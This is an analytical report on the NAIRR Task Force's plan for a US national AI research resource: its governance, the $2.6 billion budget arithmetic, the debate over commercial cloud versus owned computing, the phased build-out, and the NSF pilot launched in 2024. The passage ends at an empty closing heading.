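# The NAIRR Task Force's $2.6 billion budget and phased plan for a US national AI research resource

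## What the Task Force proposed, and who would supply and pay for it

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is a shared national system of computing power, data, software and training for AI research. The NAIRR Task Force, a US federal advisory committee, proposed it in January 2023 in its final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, which put the cost at about $2.6 billion over six years. The resource was meant to let researchers and students outside the largest technology companies and the richest universities do AI research they could not otherwise afford.

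### The charge from Congress

The idea came from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which in early 2020 asked the federal government to set up a task force on a "national research cloud". Of the country's top 30 computer science universities, 22 backed the request. Congress agreed in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021. It directed the Task Force to investigate whether a NAIRR was feasible and advisable, and to propose how to establish and sustain one. Congress defined the NAIRR as a resource that would give researchers and students "across scientific fields and disciplines" access to computing, AI-ready data sets stored alongside it, educational tools and user support.

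Congress listed nine things the plan had to contain, including an agency or organization to take responsibility for the resource and a way of sustaining it "through Federal funding and partnerships with the private sector". So companies were part of the brief before the Task Force first met, though Congress did not specify how large their role should be.

The Task Force had 12 members, four each from government, universities and private organizations. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university science, co-chaired it. Several members worked for likely suppliers, organizations that already ran the kind of machines a NAIRR would need, and knew what such systems cost and how they fail. Andrew Moore was a vice president at Google Cloud, Dan Stanzione directed the Texas Advanced Computing Center,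 and Frederick Streitz was chief computational scientist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

Between June 2021 and January 2023 the Task Force held 11 public meetings, heard from 65 experts and issued two requests for information. The first request, on the design of the NAIRR, drew 84 responses, including ones from Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the American Civil Liberties Union. Outside interest fell as the plan became more specific. The second request, on the interim report of May 2022, drew about two dozen responses, and a public listening session that June, scheduled for two hours, ended after 55 minutes because only eight people spoke.

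There was little dispute about the problem. In its interim report, the NAIRR Task Force (2022) wrote that some subfields of AI had become so demanding that only the largest private firms could take part. Even in cheaper subfields, cost had concentrated the work in big companies and well-resourced universities. The Task Force linked this to talent leaving academia and to a lack of diversity among researchers. Of the AI doctorates that US residents earned in 2020, about 7 percent went to Hispanic graduates and 2 percent to Black graduates.

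*Building a National AI Research Resource* (Ho, King and colleagues, 2021), a white paper commissioned by Stanford HAI, reports that new AI PhDs in 2011 were about as likely to enter industry as academia. Ten years later, two-thirds went to industry and less than a quarter to academia. Better access to computers is one plausible reason for the shift, but salaries also draw graduates to industry, and these figures cannot separate the two effects. The computing gap between universities and companies has lasted. Tech Brew (2025) cited a late 2024 Stanford policy brief which said that universities everywhere could no longer match companies in building the most advanced AI systems.

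### Who would run it

The Task Force decided against having a single agency run the NAIRR, despite the clear authority and accountability this would bring, because one agency would tend to bend the resource towards its own mission and leave researchers who depend on other agencies without what they needed. It chose instead a model called cooperative stewardship, which the National Research Council had reviewed for large physics facilities such as synchrotrons and neutron sources. At those facilities, one agency is the steward of the core machine, and partners pay for the experimental stations around it. In the NAIRR, the core would be a coordinating organization with a web portal, and the computers and data sets would be the equivalent of the stations.

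The NAIRR's top governing body is a Steering Committee of officials at about the rank of deputy or assistant secretary, from agencies with substantial AI research. The director of the White House's National AI Initiative Office chairs it. The committee approves the budget and operating plan, sets the strategy, and decides which resources the NAIRR includes and who provides them.

The next level down is a Program Management Office of 8 to 10 federal staff. It belongs to the "administrative home", the one agency that funds and oversees day-to-day operations. Most but not all Task Force members chose NSF for this role because of its ties to researchers in every field and its experience funding shared computing. The office runs the competition to select the Operating Entity, supervises its contract and hires an independent evaluator.

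Users would deal with the Operating Entity, an organization outside government that would be either a new legal body or a consortium of, for example, universities, companies and laboratories. Its staff would build the portal, write the access rules, allocate computing time, train users and connect the different machines so that one login works for all of them. Four groups (for science, technology, ethics and users) would advise it. The Operating Entity would not own most of the hardware.

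Resource providers would supply that hardware, along with data and training, under award or contract. They would include university centres, federal laboratories, companies and other bodies. The Operating Entity could therefore recommend dropping a weak supplier without having to break up its own organisation, but it would have to coordinate suppliers that got most of their money from somebody else.

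In its interim design of May 2022, the NAIRR Task Force proposed a Board of Governors, attached to the managing organization, to help set strategy and supervise the organization's executives. The final plan gave the strategic role to the federal Steering Committee, and the agencies that paid for the computers would also choose them.

Researchers could get access to these computers through computing credits that an agency attached to a research grant, or by applying to the Operating Entity. Staff would answer small requests, worth about $1,000 of computing time or storage, in under two weeks. Quarterly panels of peer reviewers would consider larger ones. The Task Force wanted a basic level of use to be free, and proposed fees only for people who needed more than their allocation or who did not otherwise qualify. Researchers, teachers and students at US universities, non-profit organizations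 and government bodies would qualify, as would small businesses with federal research grants. Larger companies could have limited access for work in the public interest.

### Two channels of money

Congress would fund the NAIRR in two ways. It would fund the Operating Entity and the evaluator through the administrative home, NSF, and the resource providers through many agencies, each with its own appropriation. The resource providers would receive $2.25 billion of the $2.6 billion, so NSF would not control most of the spending on the NAIRR.

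Each agency would include money for NAIRR resources in its annual budget request. It could then fund a provider on its own or join other agencies in a common call for proposals, coordinated by the Program Management Office. The Task Force preferred common calls because few agencies would want to buy a large computer alone, and a joint competition makes it easier to get machines that work together. It also allowed an agency to give the Operating Entity money to buy a service directly, such as cloud computing. Finally, it asked Congress to make the agencies' ordinary AI research budgets large enough for grants to include time on the NAIRR.

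A good argument for spreading the money across agencies is that a health agency, for example, has its own reasons to pay for secure access to medical data and would be more likely to defend a resource that served its own researchers. But the arrangement is fragile because several agencies must request money in the same years, and Congress must approve each request in a separate bill. If Congress funded the portal but not the computers, the portal would be of little use.

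The draft bill that the Task Force attached to its report shows the imbalance. It requires the director of NSF to act, saying that the director "shall establish" the NAIRR within 12 months, but only allows the other agencies on the Steering Committee to contribute, saying that they "are authorized to provide" resources or money for them. The bill would have authorized the programme, but funding it would have required a separate appropriations law.

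### The mix of suppliers

The Task Force named three sources of computing. Agencies could pay to expand existing machines at a university centre or a federally funded laboratory. They could buy dedicated time or storage from commercial cloud companies, which rent out computers over the internet. Or they could buy new, specialized facilities solely for AI research. The Task Force did not specify how much each source should supply. That would depend on who bid and which bids won, judged on scientific and technical merit, cost effectiveness and fit with the NAIRR's goals.

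The Task Force did set some minimum requirements. The system had to include at least one supercomputer, existing or new, that could train a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The first set of resources was also to include something experimental, such as a new type of AI chip. Data providers would compete as well, some offering open data and others offering secure access to sensitive records.

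Commercial clouds had a second way in, outside the competition. The Operating Entity was to negotiate "one or more public cloud contracts at discounted rates", so that users could have the latest hardware quickly and work next to data already stored there. This second reason is easy to overlook. AI data sets can run to many terabytes, which take hours to move over ordinary connections, and government agencies had already put a great deal of data on commercial machines. The Task Force cites over 36 petabytes of genomic sequences on two commercial clouds and 10 petabytes of weather and environmental data on three. (A petabyte is a thousand terabytes.)

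Two federal programmes served as models. STRIDES, at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), gives researchers access to Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. CloudBank, an NSF pilot, offers those three services and IBM's cloud through one portal. Ho and colleagues report that scientists request cloud time in their NSF grant applications, then spend it with whichever company suits the project. The San Diego Supercomputer Center built the portal, and the University of California, San Diego, manages the accounts. Bulk purchasing and the university system's discounts lower the price, and NSF forbids the universities to add overhead charges.

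The Task Force suggested that companies might also take part by giving computing time, models, data or software in exchange for access to NAIRR resources. It mentioned recruitment and research collaboration as other benefits for partners. These in-kind contributions would make a federal budget go further, but companies would decide what to give, which is a poor basis for planning a national system if the contributions become a large part of it.

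### The dispute over commercial clouds

The quickest way to start a NAIRR is to rent computing from cloud companies. Ho and colleagues estimated that a new public supercomputer takes about two years to build, not counting the time needed to choose a contractor. Cloud companies already have the machines, replace them constantly and charge only for what a customer uses, so the programme could grow or shrink with demand. Many AI researchers also know the software. John Etchemendy, a director of Stanford HAI, told *Science* that a purpose-built supercomputer centre "would be obsolete within a few years".

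This last point is weaker than it sounds. Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, was the world's fastest when it opened in 2018 and still second in 2020. The Department of Energy usually keeps such machines for about seven years, and a buyer can plan for aging hardware by replacing part of the system at a time.

The main objection to renting is the price. Ho and colleagues gathered earlier cost comparisons from universities and from Compute Canada, which ran shared research computing for Canadian academics. They then compared the cost of Summit over five years with that of comparable hardware on Amazon Web Services, including a 10 percent discount that one major university had negotiated.

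| Comparison in Ho and colleagues | Cost of commercial cloud relative to owned machines |
|---|---|
| Purdue University, five years | 2.7 times (Amazon), 3.2 times (Microsoft), 5.5 times (Google) |
| Indiana University, three-year cloud reservation | about 2.5 times ($24.9 million against $10.1 million) |
| Virginia Tech, five years | about 8.8 times ($136.3 million against $15.5 million) |
| Compute Canada, 2016 | 4 to 10 times; 40 times for storage |
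| Amazon and Summit, five years, constant use | 7.5 times |
| Amazon and Summit, five years, strongly varying use | 2.8 times |

The government would need an 88 percent discount from Amazon's list price to match Summit's cost under constant use, far more than any ordinary educational discount. If Amazon's price after a 10 percent discount is 7.5 times Summit's cost, its list price is about 8.3 times, and 12 percent of that roughly equals Summit's cost.

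The estimates vary widely, mostly because they depend on how busy the owned machine is. A supercomputer costs nearly as much idle as it does full, while an idle cloud account costs little. A national system with a queue of applicants should stay busy, which favours ownership, and scheduling software can even out the peaks. Ho and colleagues note that their comparison freezes prices for five years in a fast-moving market and may miss some of a public facility's costs beyond hardware. But it also favours the cloud by leaving out most of the difference in storage costs and by using ordinary commercial prices, which federal security rules would probably push up. Under steady use, these limits seem unlikely to reverse the finding that ownership is cheaper. That finding also runs against the interests of several donors to Stanford HAI, which disclosed financial or cloud support from Amazon, Google,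 IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The white paper recommended expanding cloud credits immediately while running a trial of publicly owned machines to see whether they could be as easy to use. Stanford HAI's *Recommendations on Implementing Initial Findings and Recommendations* (2022) later welcomed the interim report because most of its recommendations "aligned very closely" with the white paper.

The AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research institutes that study the social effects of technology, raised a more basic objection. In their response to the first request for information, they urged the Task Force to recommend against shared infrastructure altogether. They argued that only the large technology companies could supply enough computing, together with the software environments in which AI research happens, so a NAIRR would license its infrastructure from them. They said public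 money would then strengthen the firms whose dominance it was supposed to offset, and make them harder to regulate. The institutes wanted the money to go instead to scholarships for underrepresented students, research on AI's social effects and public control over the technology.

Their premise is too strong for hardware. The Department of Energy owned two of the world's three fastest computers at the time, and Compute Canada served about 16,000 researchers from five systems at universities, though demand there far exceeded capacity. They had a better case on software. Ho and colleagues largely concede it, and wanted a trial because they considered the usability of public systems at this scale unproven. Ho and colleagues also reply that a publicly owned system would still depend on companies, because someone has to build the machine and the makers of advanced hardware are also few. That is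 true, but they overlook that buying a computer once and renting one indefinitely create different degrees of dependence.

The Task Force heard from critics, including Kate Crawford of AI Now, whom its members consulted, and danah boyd, the founder of Data & Society, who spoke at its December 2021 meeting. The final plan includes one feature relevant to their concern, a standard open-source software environment that would run on every provider's machines. Researchers could move from a commercial cloud to a university centre without starting again, which would make them less dependent on any one provider. But the criteria for awards do not cap the cloud companies' share of the money.

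The draft bill went further in the companies' favour. It listed both "on-premises" and cloud-based computing among the resources the NAIRR "shall offer", so a wholly public system would not have complied. Sarah Myers West, AI Now's co-executive director, was still sceptical of the project's aims when Marketplace interviewed her for *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024), some months after NSF launched a pilot with government and private partners.

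## How the $2.6 billion was calculated and divided

The NAIRR Task Force split its budget into three parts. Resource providers receive $375 million a year. The Operating Entity receives $60 million a year, plus $10 million in the first year to get started. An outside evaluator receives $5 million a year.

| Budget line | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 6 | All six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource providers | $375M | $375M | $2.25B |
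| Operating Entity | $70M | $60M | $370M |
| Outside evaluation | $5M | $5M | $30M |
| Sum | $450M | $440M | $2.65B |

The Task Force gave the total as about $2.6 billion. Its draft bill would have authorized $440 million for each fiscal year from 2023 to 2028, or $2.64 billion. This excludes an extra $10 million for startup, the only item specific to the launch. The $2.6 billion covers six years of operation, although MeriTalk's headline, *AI Task Force Asks Congress for $2.6B to Stand Up R&D Hub*, makes it look like the price of a launch.

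The budget has no line for the federal staff of the Program Management Office. The Task Force asked Congress to word the administrative home's appropriation so that it could cover them too. The evaluator has its own line, but the Task Force wrote in an appendix that the money should come from the Operating Entity's funds. The sum is small, but an evaluator should not rely on the organization it is evaluating for payment.

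### The Operating Entity's $60 million a year

| Cost | Each year | Year 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Central portal and connecting the resources | $10M | $15M |
| Training and user support | $15M | $15M |
| Data integration and curation | $5M | $10M |
| Internal research and technology development | $15M | $15M |
| Other, such as advisory boards and governance | $15M | $15M |
| Total | $60M | $70M |

None of these budget lines covers large-scale computer purchases. If the Operating Entity signed a large cloud contract, the agencies would have to fund the computing.

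The Task Force based the total on a rule of thumb that operating a complex computing system for a year costs about 20 percent of what its resources cost. For $375 million in resources, that would be $75 million. The Task Force planned $60 million for operations, or 16 percent, and did not explain the difference.

### From one agency's spending to a national budget

The Task Force based its estimate for resource providers on what one unnamed agency spent on advanced computing in fiscal years 2016 to 2021. Researchers had wanted more computing time than was available, so the Task Force raised the sum to allow for "known oversubscription of about 125 percent". It concluded that the agency would have needed just over $1 billion to serve about 19,000 users, who worked on some 2,300 projects with about $6 billion of federal research funding. That comes to about $53 million per 1,000 users, or $169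 million per $1 billion of research funding.

The Task Force then scaled this up to AI research as a whole. It assumed that every federally funded AI researcher in the groups it wanted to reach would use the NAIRR to some extent, and that the average user would need about as much computing as a typical researcher on existing systems. It added money for data, software, education and training, and allowed for rapid growth in both the AI community and the scale of investment, which brought the total to $2.25 billion.

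The published plan omits most of this second stage. The Task Force did not give the number of AI researchers, a growth rate, or separate amounts for data, software and training. It also did not give the agency's actual spending, which readers cannot calculate because "oversubscription of about 125 percent" could mean that demand was 1.25 times supply or that it exceeded supply by 125 percent. The original spending would be about $800 million on the first reading and $450 million on the second.

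The most serious gap is the number of researchers, because the Task Force did not say which definition of an AI researcher it used. In a note, it cited an analysis that found 404,858 people at US institutions who had published at least one AI-related paper between 2016 and 2021, but only 14,619 who had published five or more. At $53 million per 1,000 users, the smaller group would cost about $775 million over six years and the larger one about $21 billion. A definition somewhere between these two would justify $2.25 billion.

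The official summaries of the Task Force's meetings do not show how the budget was calculated. The White House's *Readout of the Ninth National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Task Force* (2022) mentions a discussion of the capacity that users would have on "day one" and beyond, but gives no figures. The White House's *Readout of the Tenth Meeting of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2022) covers the timeline, security, data and governance, but not the cost. Antypas (2024), in *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot*, a presentation for NSF, labelled the funding "only an estimate from the Task Force".

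### Buying a third of the system every two years

The $2.25 billion pays for three rounds of $750 million, one every two years. Each round funds a cohort of at least six providers for up to six years. Once three cohorts are running, the NAIRR has at least 18 providers, and each new cohort then replaces the oldest. The Task Force chose this schedule because AI hardware becomes outdated quickly. Staggered purchases keep some recent machines in the system and give users time to move off the old ones, whereas the machines from a single large purchase would all age at once.

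No award could exceed $200 million. The Task Force reserved the largest awards for big computers and wanted lower caps for data and services. A $750 million cohort could include three awards at the cap, with $150 million left for at least three other providers. The cap stops one or two sites from taking most of the money, but it also limits the size of any single machine.

An award has to cover both buying a machine and running it. Drawing on other federally funded computing centres, the Task Force held that a year's operation, including staff, maintenance and power, should cost no more than 20 percent of the purchase price. If the purchase price is P, a six-year award costs

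P + (6 × 0.2P) = 2.2P

The purchase then takes 1/2.2 of the award, or about 45 percent, and operation takes the other 55 percent. At the $200 million cap, that is about $90 million to buy the machine and about $110 million to run it.

Most of the operating costs are in the resource providers' line of the budget rather than the Operating Entity's. If every award followed the 45/55 split between equipment and operations, about $1.24 billion of the providers' $2.25 billion would go to operations, more than three times the Operating Entity's whole budget. About $1 billion would go to equipment, though the actual amount may be lower because a provider that offers training buys almost none.

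The awards also continue past the six-year budget. A cohort funded in year 3 could serve users until the end of year 8, and one funded in year 5 until the end of year 10. About a third of the service bought with the $2.25 billion would therefore be delivered after year 6. If Congress stopped funding the NAIRR at that point, it would shrink as each cohort's award ended.

### The capacity target

The Task Force measured computing capacity in quad-GPU node-hours, or hours on a machine with four graphics processors (GPUs). It wanted 48 to 60 million node-hours when the NAIRR first opened, enough to give 50,000 researchers and students 1,000 hours each. It wanted 140 to 180 million once the NAIRR reached full capacity, enough to give 150,000 people the same amount. These appear to be yearly amounts, although the Task Force wrote "per year" only for the number of large projects.

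It used GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2020, to describe the scale of those large projects. At full capacity, the NAIRR could give 75,000 people 1,000 node-hours each and still let up to 120 teams a year work on problems of GPT-3's scale. At opening, it could support 25,000 people and 40 teams. Each team would thus use about 625,000 node-hours, as much as 625 ordinary users.

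The Task Force used GPT-3, a model from 2020, to size a resource that was to open around 2025. It called GPT-3 one of the largest models to date, but elsewhere in the same document it listed two models from 2021 with 1.6 and 1.75 trillion parameters. Parameter counts alone are a poor guide to training cost, which also depends on the amount of data and the number of training runs.

The target was very large by the standards of public computing. Perlmutter, a Department of Energy supercomputer with four GPUs in each GPU node, delivered 5 million GPU node-hours to 1,672 users in 2022, according to *NUG Metrics 2022* (2022), a presentation from NERSC, the centre that runs the machine. The NAIRR's full target is 28 to 36 times as much. This comparison somewhat overstates the NAIRR's relative size because Perlmutter was still opening up to users that year, though it had an 81-day backlog of GPU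 jobs.

Delta, at the University of Illinois, is closer to what a university centre might offer, with 800 GPUs according to a NAIRR Pilot presentation. Running continuously, it would supply about 1.75 million quad-GPU node-hours a year, so the full target is equivalent to 80 to 100 Deltas. If the NAIRR had only its minimum of 18 providers, each would have to supply the equivalent of four to six Deltas, or more if some offered only data or training.

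### Testing the budget against the target

The Task Force did not publish a calculation linking its budget to its capacity target. The arithmetic in the rest of this section is the author's own.

At the historical rate of $53 million per 1,000 users, $2.25 billion would serve about 42,000 users over six years. The target is 150,000 users, which would cost about $8 billion at that rate.

The other test is the price of computing. If $375 million a year has to supply 140 to 180 million node-hours, each one can cost only about $2.10 to $2.70, assuming that all the money goes to computing and that machines work for the full six years of an award. If a fifth went to data, software and training, each node-hour could cost only $1.70 to $2.10.

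The price per node-hour helps explain the gap in users. At $2.10 to $2.70, the historical $53,000 per user over six years would buy 3,300 to 4,200 node-hours a year, far more than the target's 1,000. Perlmutter's users averaged about 3,000 in 2022. The budget therefore seems to be based on existing supercomputer users, while the capacity target assumes people who need perhaps a third as much. That lower figure does not fit the Task Force's assumption that an average NAIRR user would resemble a typical existing one, although light use is plausible for the students and newcomers the NAIRR was supposed to attract, and a few very large projects can raise an average.

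Commercial clouds were much dearer than $2.70.

| Four GPUs for one hour | Price |
|---|---|
| Implied by the NAIRR budget | $2.10 to $2.70 |
| Amazon, A100 chips, on demand | $16.39 |
| Amazon, A100 chips, one-year reservation | about $10 |
| Amazon, A100 chips, three-year reservation | $5.79 |
| Google, older V100 chips, on demand | $9.92 |
| Google, older V100 chips, three-year commitment | $4.46 |

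The Amazon figures are half the launch prices that Millman, in *AWS launches next-gen GPU instances for machine learning*, reported for a server with eight of Nvidia's A100 chips. The on-demand price seems to have held through 2022 and 2023. Vantage's *p4d.24xlarge*, a price-tracking page, now lists the server at $21.96 an hour, down from $32.77 at launch, which matches the 33 percent cut that AWS (2025) announced from June 2025. The reserved prices may have changed before then. The Google figures cover the chips alone. They come from Google Cloud's *GPU pricing*, a current list, so they are only a rough guide to prices in 2022–23.

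At Amazon's price for a three-year reservation, $375 million would rent about 65 million node-hours a year, enough for the opening target but less than half of the full target. At the on-demand price, it would rent about 23 million.

Machines that universities and federal laboratories own are harder to price, because researchers usually receive an allocation of time on them instead of paying by the hour. Ho and colleagues gathered comparisons that allow a rough estimate. Amazon would need to offer an 88 percent discount to match Summit's cost, which would bring $16.39 down to about $2. Indiana University's ratio of about 2.5 for a three-year reservation would put an owned node-hour at about $2.30. Both ratios come from older hardware and may not apply exactly to the A100, but they suggest that the implied price was achievable on owned machines that were kept busy.

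The budget left little room for more expensive computing. If owned machines cost $2 per node-hour and reserved cloud time cost $5.79, the cloud could supply a little under a fifth of the hours before the average passed $2.70. If cloud companies had won a large part of the awards at similar prices, the NAIRR would have missed its capacity target.

The budget also looks tight for big models. At the implied price, a project of GPT-3's scale would use 625,000 node-hours and cost $1.3 to $1.7 million. Yet the Task Force quoted a published estimate of about $1.6 million for training a model with 1.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because such estimates vary with the number of training runs, but the NAIRR's figure leaves little money for failed attempts.

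One large award could pay for a machine big enough for a GPT-3-scale project. At $2.10 to $2.70 per node-hour, a $200 million award would fund roughly 5,700 to 7,300 GPUs for six years. The project would occupy all of them for 14 to 18 days.

### Inflation and falling chip prices

The Task Force noted in its budget that the figures are in 2022 dollars and do not account for inflation or falling GPU prices. Inflation makes both test results worse. The draft bill set funding at $440 million every year, so the money would buy less each year. With inflation of 3 percent a year, the $375 million for providers in year 6 would be worth about $323 million in year 1 prices. Over the six years, the number of users the budget could serve at the historical rate would drop from 42,000 to between 39,000 and 40,000, and the price it could afford per node-hour would also fall.

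Cheaper chips would let the budget buy more computing. A price cut that AWS announced in 2025 lowered the cost of renting four A100s from $16.39 to about $11 an hour, and purchase prices could fall too. Only the second and third cohorts would benefit from lower purchase prices, because the first would already have bought its machines. Staff and electricity would not get cheaper with the chips. If hardware prices halved and the cost of running each machine stayed the same, the price of a six-year award per machine would fall from 2.2P to 1.7P, and $750 million would buy only 29 percent more machines. To serve 150,000 users at the historical level of use, the cost per user would have to fall by 72 percent.

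It could fall that far if newer chips did enough extra work, since the historical figure comes from machines running between 2016 and 2021. The Task Force measured capacity in node-hours, which count the same on an old GPU as on one several times faster, and it did not specify which chip it had in mind. A later cohort with expensive new chips could therefore miss the node-hour target and still give researchers more computing than the plan intended.

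## The four phases and the pilot, as planned and as carried out

The NAIRR Task Force divided the build-out into four phases. A basic service would open to users within 21 months, and the system would reach full capacity by the fourth year. These dates assumed that work would start as soon as the plan came out in January 2023.

### Phase 1: launch and choice of an operator (months 0 to 12)

Congress first had to authorize the NAIRR and appropriate money for it. The White House's National AI Initiative Office and NSF, the NAIRR's administrative home, would then form the Steering Committee, and NSF would staff the Program Management Office. Within six months, the Program Management Office and the committee would publish a call for organizations to run the NAIRR. They would review the proposals over the next six months, so that the chosen organization, called the Operating Entity, would have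 a contract and could start work by month 12. The deadlines for the next two phases run from that contract, so any delay in Congress would also delay those phases.

### Phase 2: start-up (from month 12)

The Operating Entity would hire staff, set up its advisory boards and begin designing the portal. Within six months, by about month 18, it would publish eight operating plans on matters from privacy and security to the allocation of computing time. The agencies would issue their first joint call for resource providers in the same period.

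The first call would invite owners of existing resources to join without new funding, and would pay for some existing computing sites to expand. New machines designed for AI would come with later calls. The first cohort would get extra time to bring its systems into service, because the Operating Entity would still be working out how to connect them.

### Phase 3: opening to users (by month 21)

Nine months after winning its contract, the Operating Entity would open a portal with user support, a mix of on-site and cloud computing, a system for identifying users and allocating time, and a catalogue to which researchers could add data sets. The Task Force preferred, but did not require, that the opening include a supercomputer that could train a trillion-parameter model. Sensitive data could be added later, because the legal questions would take longer to settle.

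A call at month 18 would leave only three months to collect bids, choose winners and connect their machines, whereas the Task Force had allowed six months just to choose the Operating Entity. Nobody could build a supercomputer in three months, so the opening service would have to run on existing machines that were already oversubscribed, and its capacity would depend on how much time their owners could spare.

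### Phase 4: steady state (by the fourth year)

In the last phase the agencies would keep funding new cohorts until at least 18 providers were in service. Providers could compete again from year 6. The Operating Entity would advise on what to add and retire, and would open sensitive data to vetted users. The outside evaluator would look mainly at processes in the early phases, at outcomes in years 4 to 6, and at the wider effects on research in years 7 to 9, after the six-year budget had run out.

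The Task Force had several reasons for building in stages, apart from the rapid aging of AI hardware. Connecting a few systems at a time would be easier than connecting 18 at once. Users would get access to some systems sooner, and the Operating Entity could learn from them before the agencies chose the next machines. Agencies new to AI would also have time to find out what their researchers needed.

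### Conflicting dates for full capacity

The Task Force gave inconsistent dates for full capacity. It wanted steady state by the fourth year, but elsewhere it expected three times the opening capacity "near the end of year 2". It also wanted the agencies to have funded everything needed for full capacity within three years of the opening, which would be month 57.

Part of the confusion comes from how the Task Force counted years. It placed the opening both at month 21 and in "late year 1", so it seems to have sometimes counted the first twelve months as year 0. By that count, year 2 ends at month 36.

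The year 2 date is still too early for full capacity, which needed three cohorts funded two years apart. If the first call came at month 18, the second would come at month 42 and the third at month 66. At month 36 the NAIRR would have had one cohort and room for about 50,000 people, not 150,000. Month 57 would also be too early, since it falls before the third call.

The purchase schedule is the best guide to when the resource would reach full capacity, because the budget depends on it. Under that schedule, full capacity would come in the sixth year at the earliest, which is the second half of 2028 with a start in January 2023.

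### The pilot option

Even on the fastest schedule, researchers would have waited almost two years for any computing. The Task Force therefore proposed an optional pilot alongside the four phases. The Program Management Office would give supplementary funds to existing national computing centres and other providers, and invite AI researchers to apply for the extra computing time. Access could begin in year 0. The pilot would wind down in year 2, once the full system was running, and the office would use what it had learned from it.

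Under this option, the Program Management Office would have to run the pilot while still being set up, so the Task Force noted that the agencies would need interim management arrangements quickly.

### The pilot that NSF launched

Congress had not authorized the NAIRR by the end of 2023, and the pilot began under a presidential order instead. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required the director of NSF to launch a pilot within 90 days, "consistent with past recommendations of the NAIRR Task Force". NSF launched it on 24 January 2024, four days before the deadline.

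An executive order cannot appropriate money, so NSF had to work with what agencies already owned and what companies would give. NSF's 2024 slides, *NAIRR Pilot*, described a "best effort, proof of concept approach" that would try out the main elements of the NAIRR at a limited scale. Ten other federal agencies and 25 companies, non-profits and philanthropies joined at the start, according to NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D*. The pilot had four parts: open research, secure research with sensitive data, software that works across different systems, and teaching.

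The American Institute of Physics's science policy news listed six publicly funded computing resources in the early pilot, including Delta in Illinois, two machines at the Texas Advanced Computing Center, and Summit at Oak Ridge, which was already due for retirement. Of the first 35 projects, 27 ran on systems funded by NSF, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*.

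Companies added cloud time, AI models and software. FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support* describes the first four contributions below, and NSF announced the fifth later.

| Donor | Gift | Stated use |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30 million in support, including $24 million of computing | General |
| Microsoft | $20 million in cloud credits, plus access to models | General |
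| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in model credits | Research on AI safety, evaluation and social effects |
| OpenAI | Up to $250,000 in model access or ChatGPT accounts | Historically Black and other minority-serving institutions |
| Voltage Park, a cloud company | 1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips | A range of science and engineering |

Anthropic also gave ten climate researchers access to its Claude model. Fierce Sensors' *NAIRR pilot gets $30M from Nvidia, $20M from Azure* reported that agencies and companies were each expected to contribute tens of millions of dollars over two years. The Task Force's plan budgeted $375 million a year for providers.

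The gifts also add less computing than their dollar values suggest. Microsoft's $20 million would buy about 1.2 million quad-GPU node-hours at prices close to Amazon's on-demand rate of $16.39 per node-hour, compared with 7 to 10 million at the $2.10 to $2.70 implied by the Task Force's budget. Voltage Park's million GPU hours equal 250,000 quad-GPU node-hours, about half a percent of what the Task Force wanted for the first year, though on much faster chips than a buyer could get in 2022.

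*The NAIRR Pilot*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimated that the early pilot's combined systems were equivalent to roughly 5,000 H100 chips, and that projects had access to them for about 3.3 million GPU or node hours. That was probably enough to train one model like GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, but not GPT-4. Even if every hour had been on a four-GPU machine, the total would be about 7 percent of the Task Force's lower target for the opening. The estimate predates several gifts, so the pilot's capacity has probably grown since.

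### Demand and users

Researchers applied to the pilot with proposals of under three pages, each read by at least two reviewers. According to a September 2025 presentation (NAIRR Pilot, 2025), reviews took place about once a month, and applicants heard back within three months. A committee then matched successful projects to resources and could grant less than they requested if too little was available. Projects had 12 months to use the resources and had to publish their results openly.

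By April 2025 the pilot had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects (Antypas, 2025, *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*), or at least 1.7 requests for each approved project. This ratio is a poor measure of unmet demand because some requests may still have been under review, others may have been weak, and approved projects could receive less than they wanted. A count of the hours requested and granted would be much more useful for planning a full system.

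Antypas also reported that 80 percent of partner resources were in use. Some contributions therefore went unused while other requests went unfilled, which suggests that partners' offers did not always match researchers' needs. Consistent with this, she concluded from the first year that researchers wanted faster and more interactive access to computing and secure systems for sensitive data, and that the largest projects might need to form consortia.

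In its first two years, the pilot supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. After two and a half years, it had supported about 900 research teams and educators, in all 50 states. These figures are hard to compare with the Task Force's target of 50,000 people at the opening, because the Task Force counted individuals, but at ten people per team the pilot would have reached 9,000.

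### Donors and paid providers

Under the plan, companies would have had to include user-support staff in their bids, and those that won awards would have had to serve the NAIRR for up to six years. The Operating Entity would have set each provider's milestones, and an outside evaluator would have reviewed the provider's work midway. A provider that kept failing would have gone on probation and then lost its place.

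Donors to the pilot chose how much to give and sometimes, as with OpenAI and Anthropic, who could use it. The Task Force had treated such gifts as a supplement to paid providers.

Donors also took part in allocating resources, because the matching committee included a representative of every resource provider. Applicants could ask to keep their proposals hidden from companies, but only if they requested government-funded resources alone. A researcher looking for faults in a company's model might well want that protection, but would have to give up all donated computing to get it.

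The gifts added variety to the pilot, including access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which public computing centres could not have supplied on their own. Antypas, whose NSF office oversaw the work, called the partnership "VERY advantageous" for this reason. At the end of March 2025, a majority of projects (266) were using agency resources and 172 were using industry resources, with some using both.

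### From pilot to Operations Center

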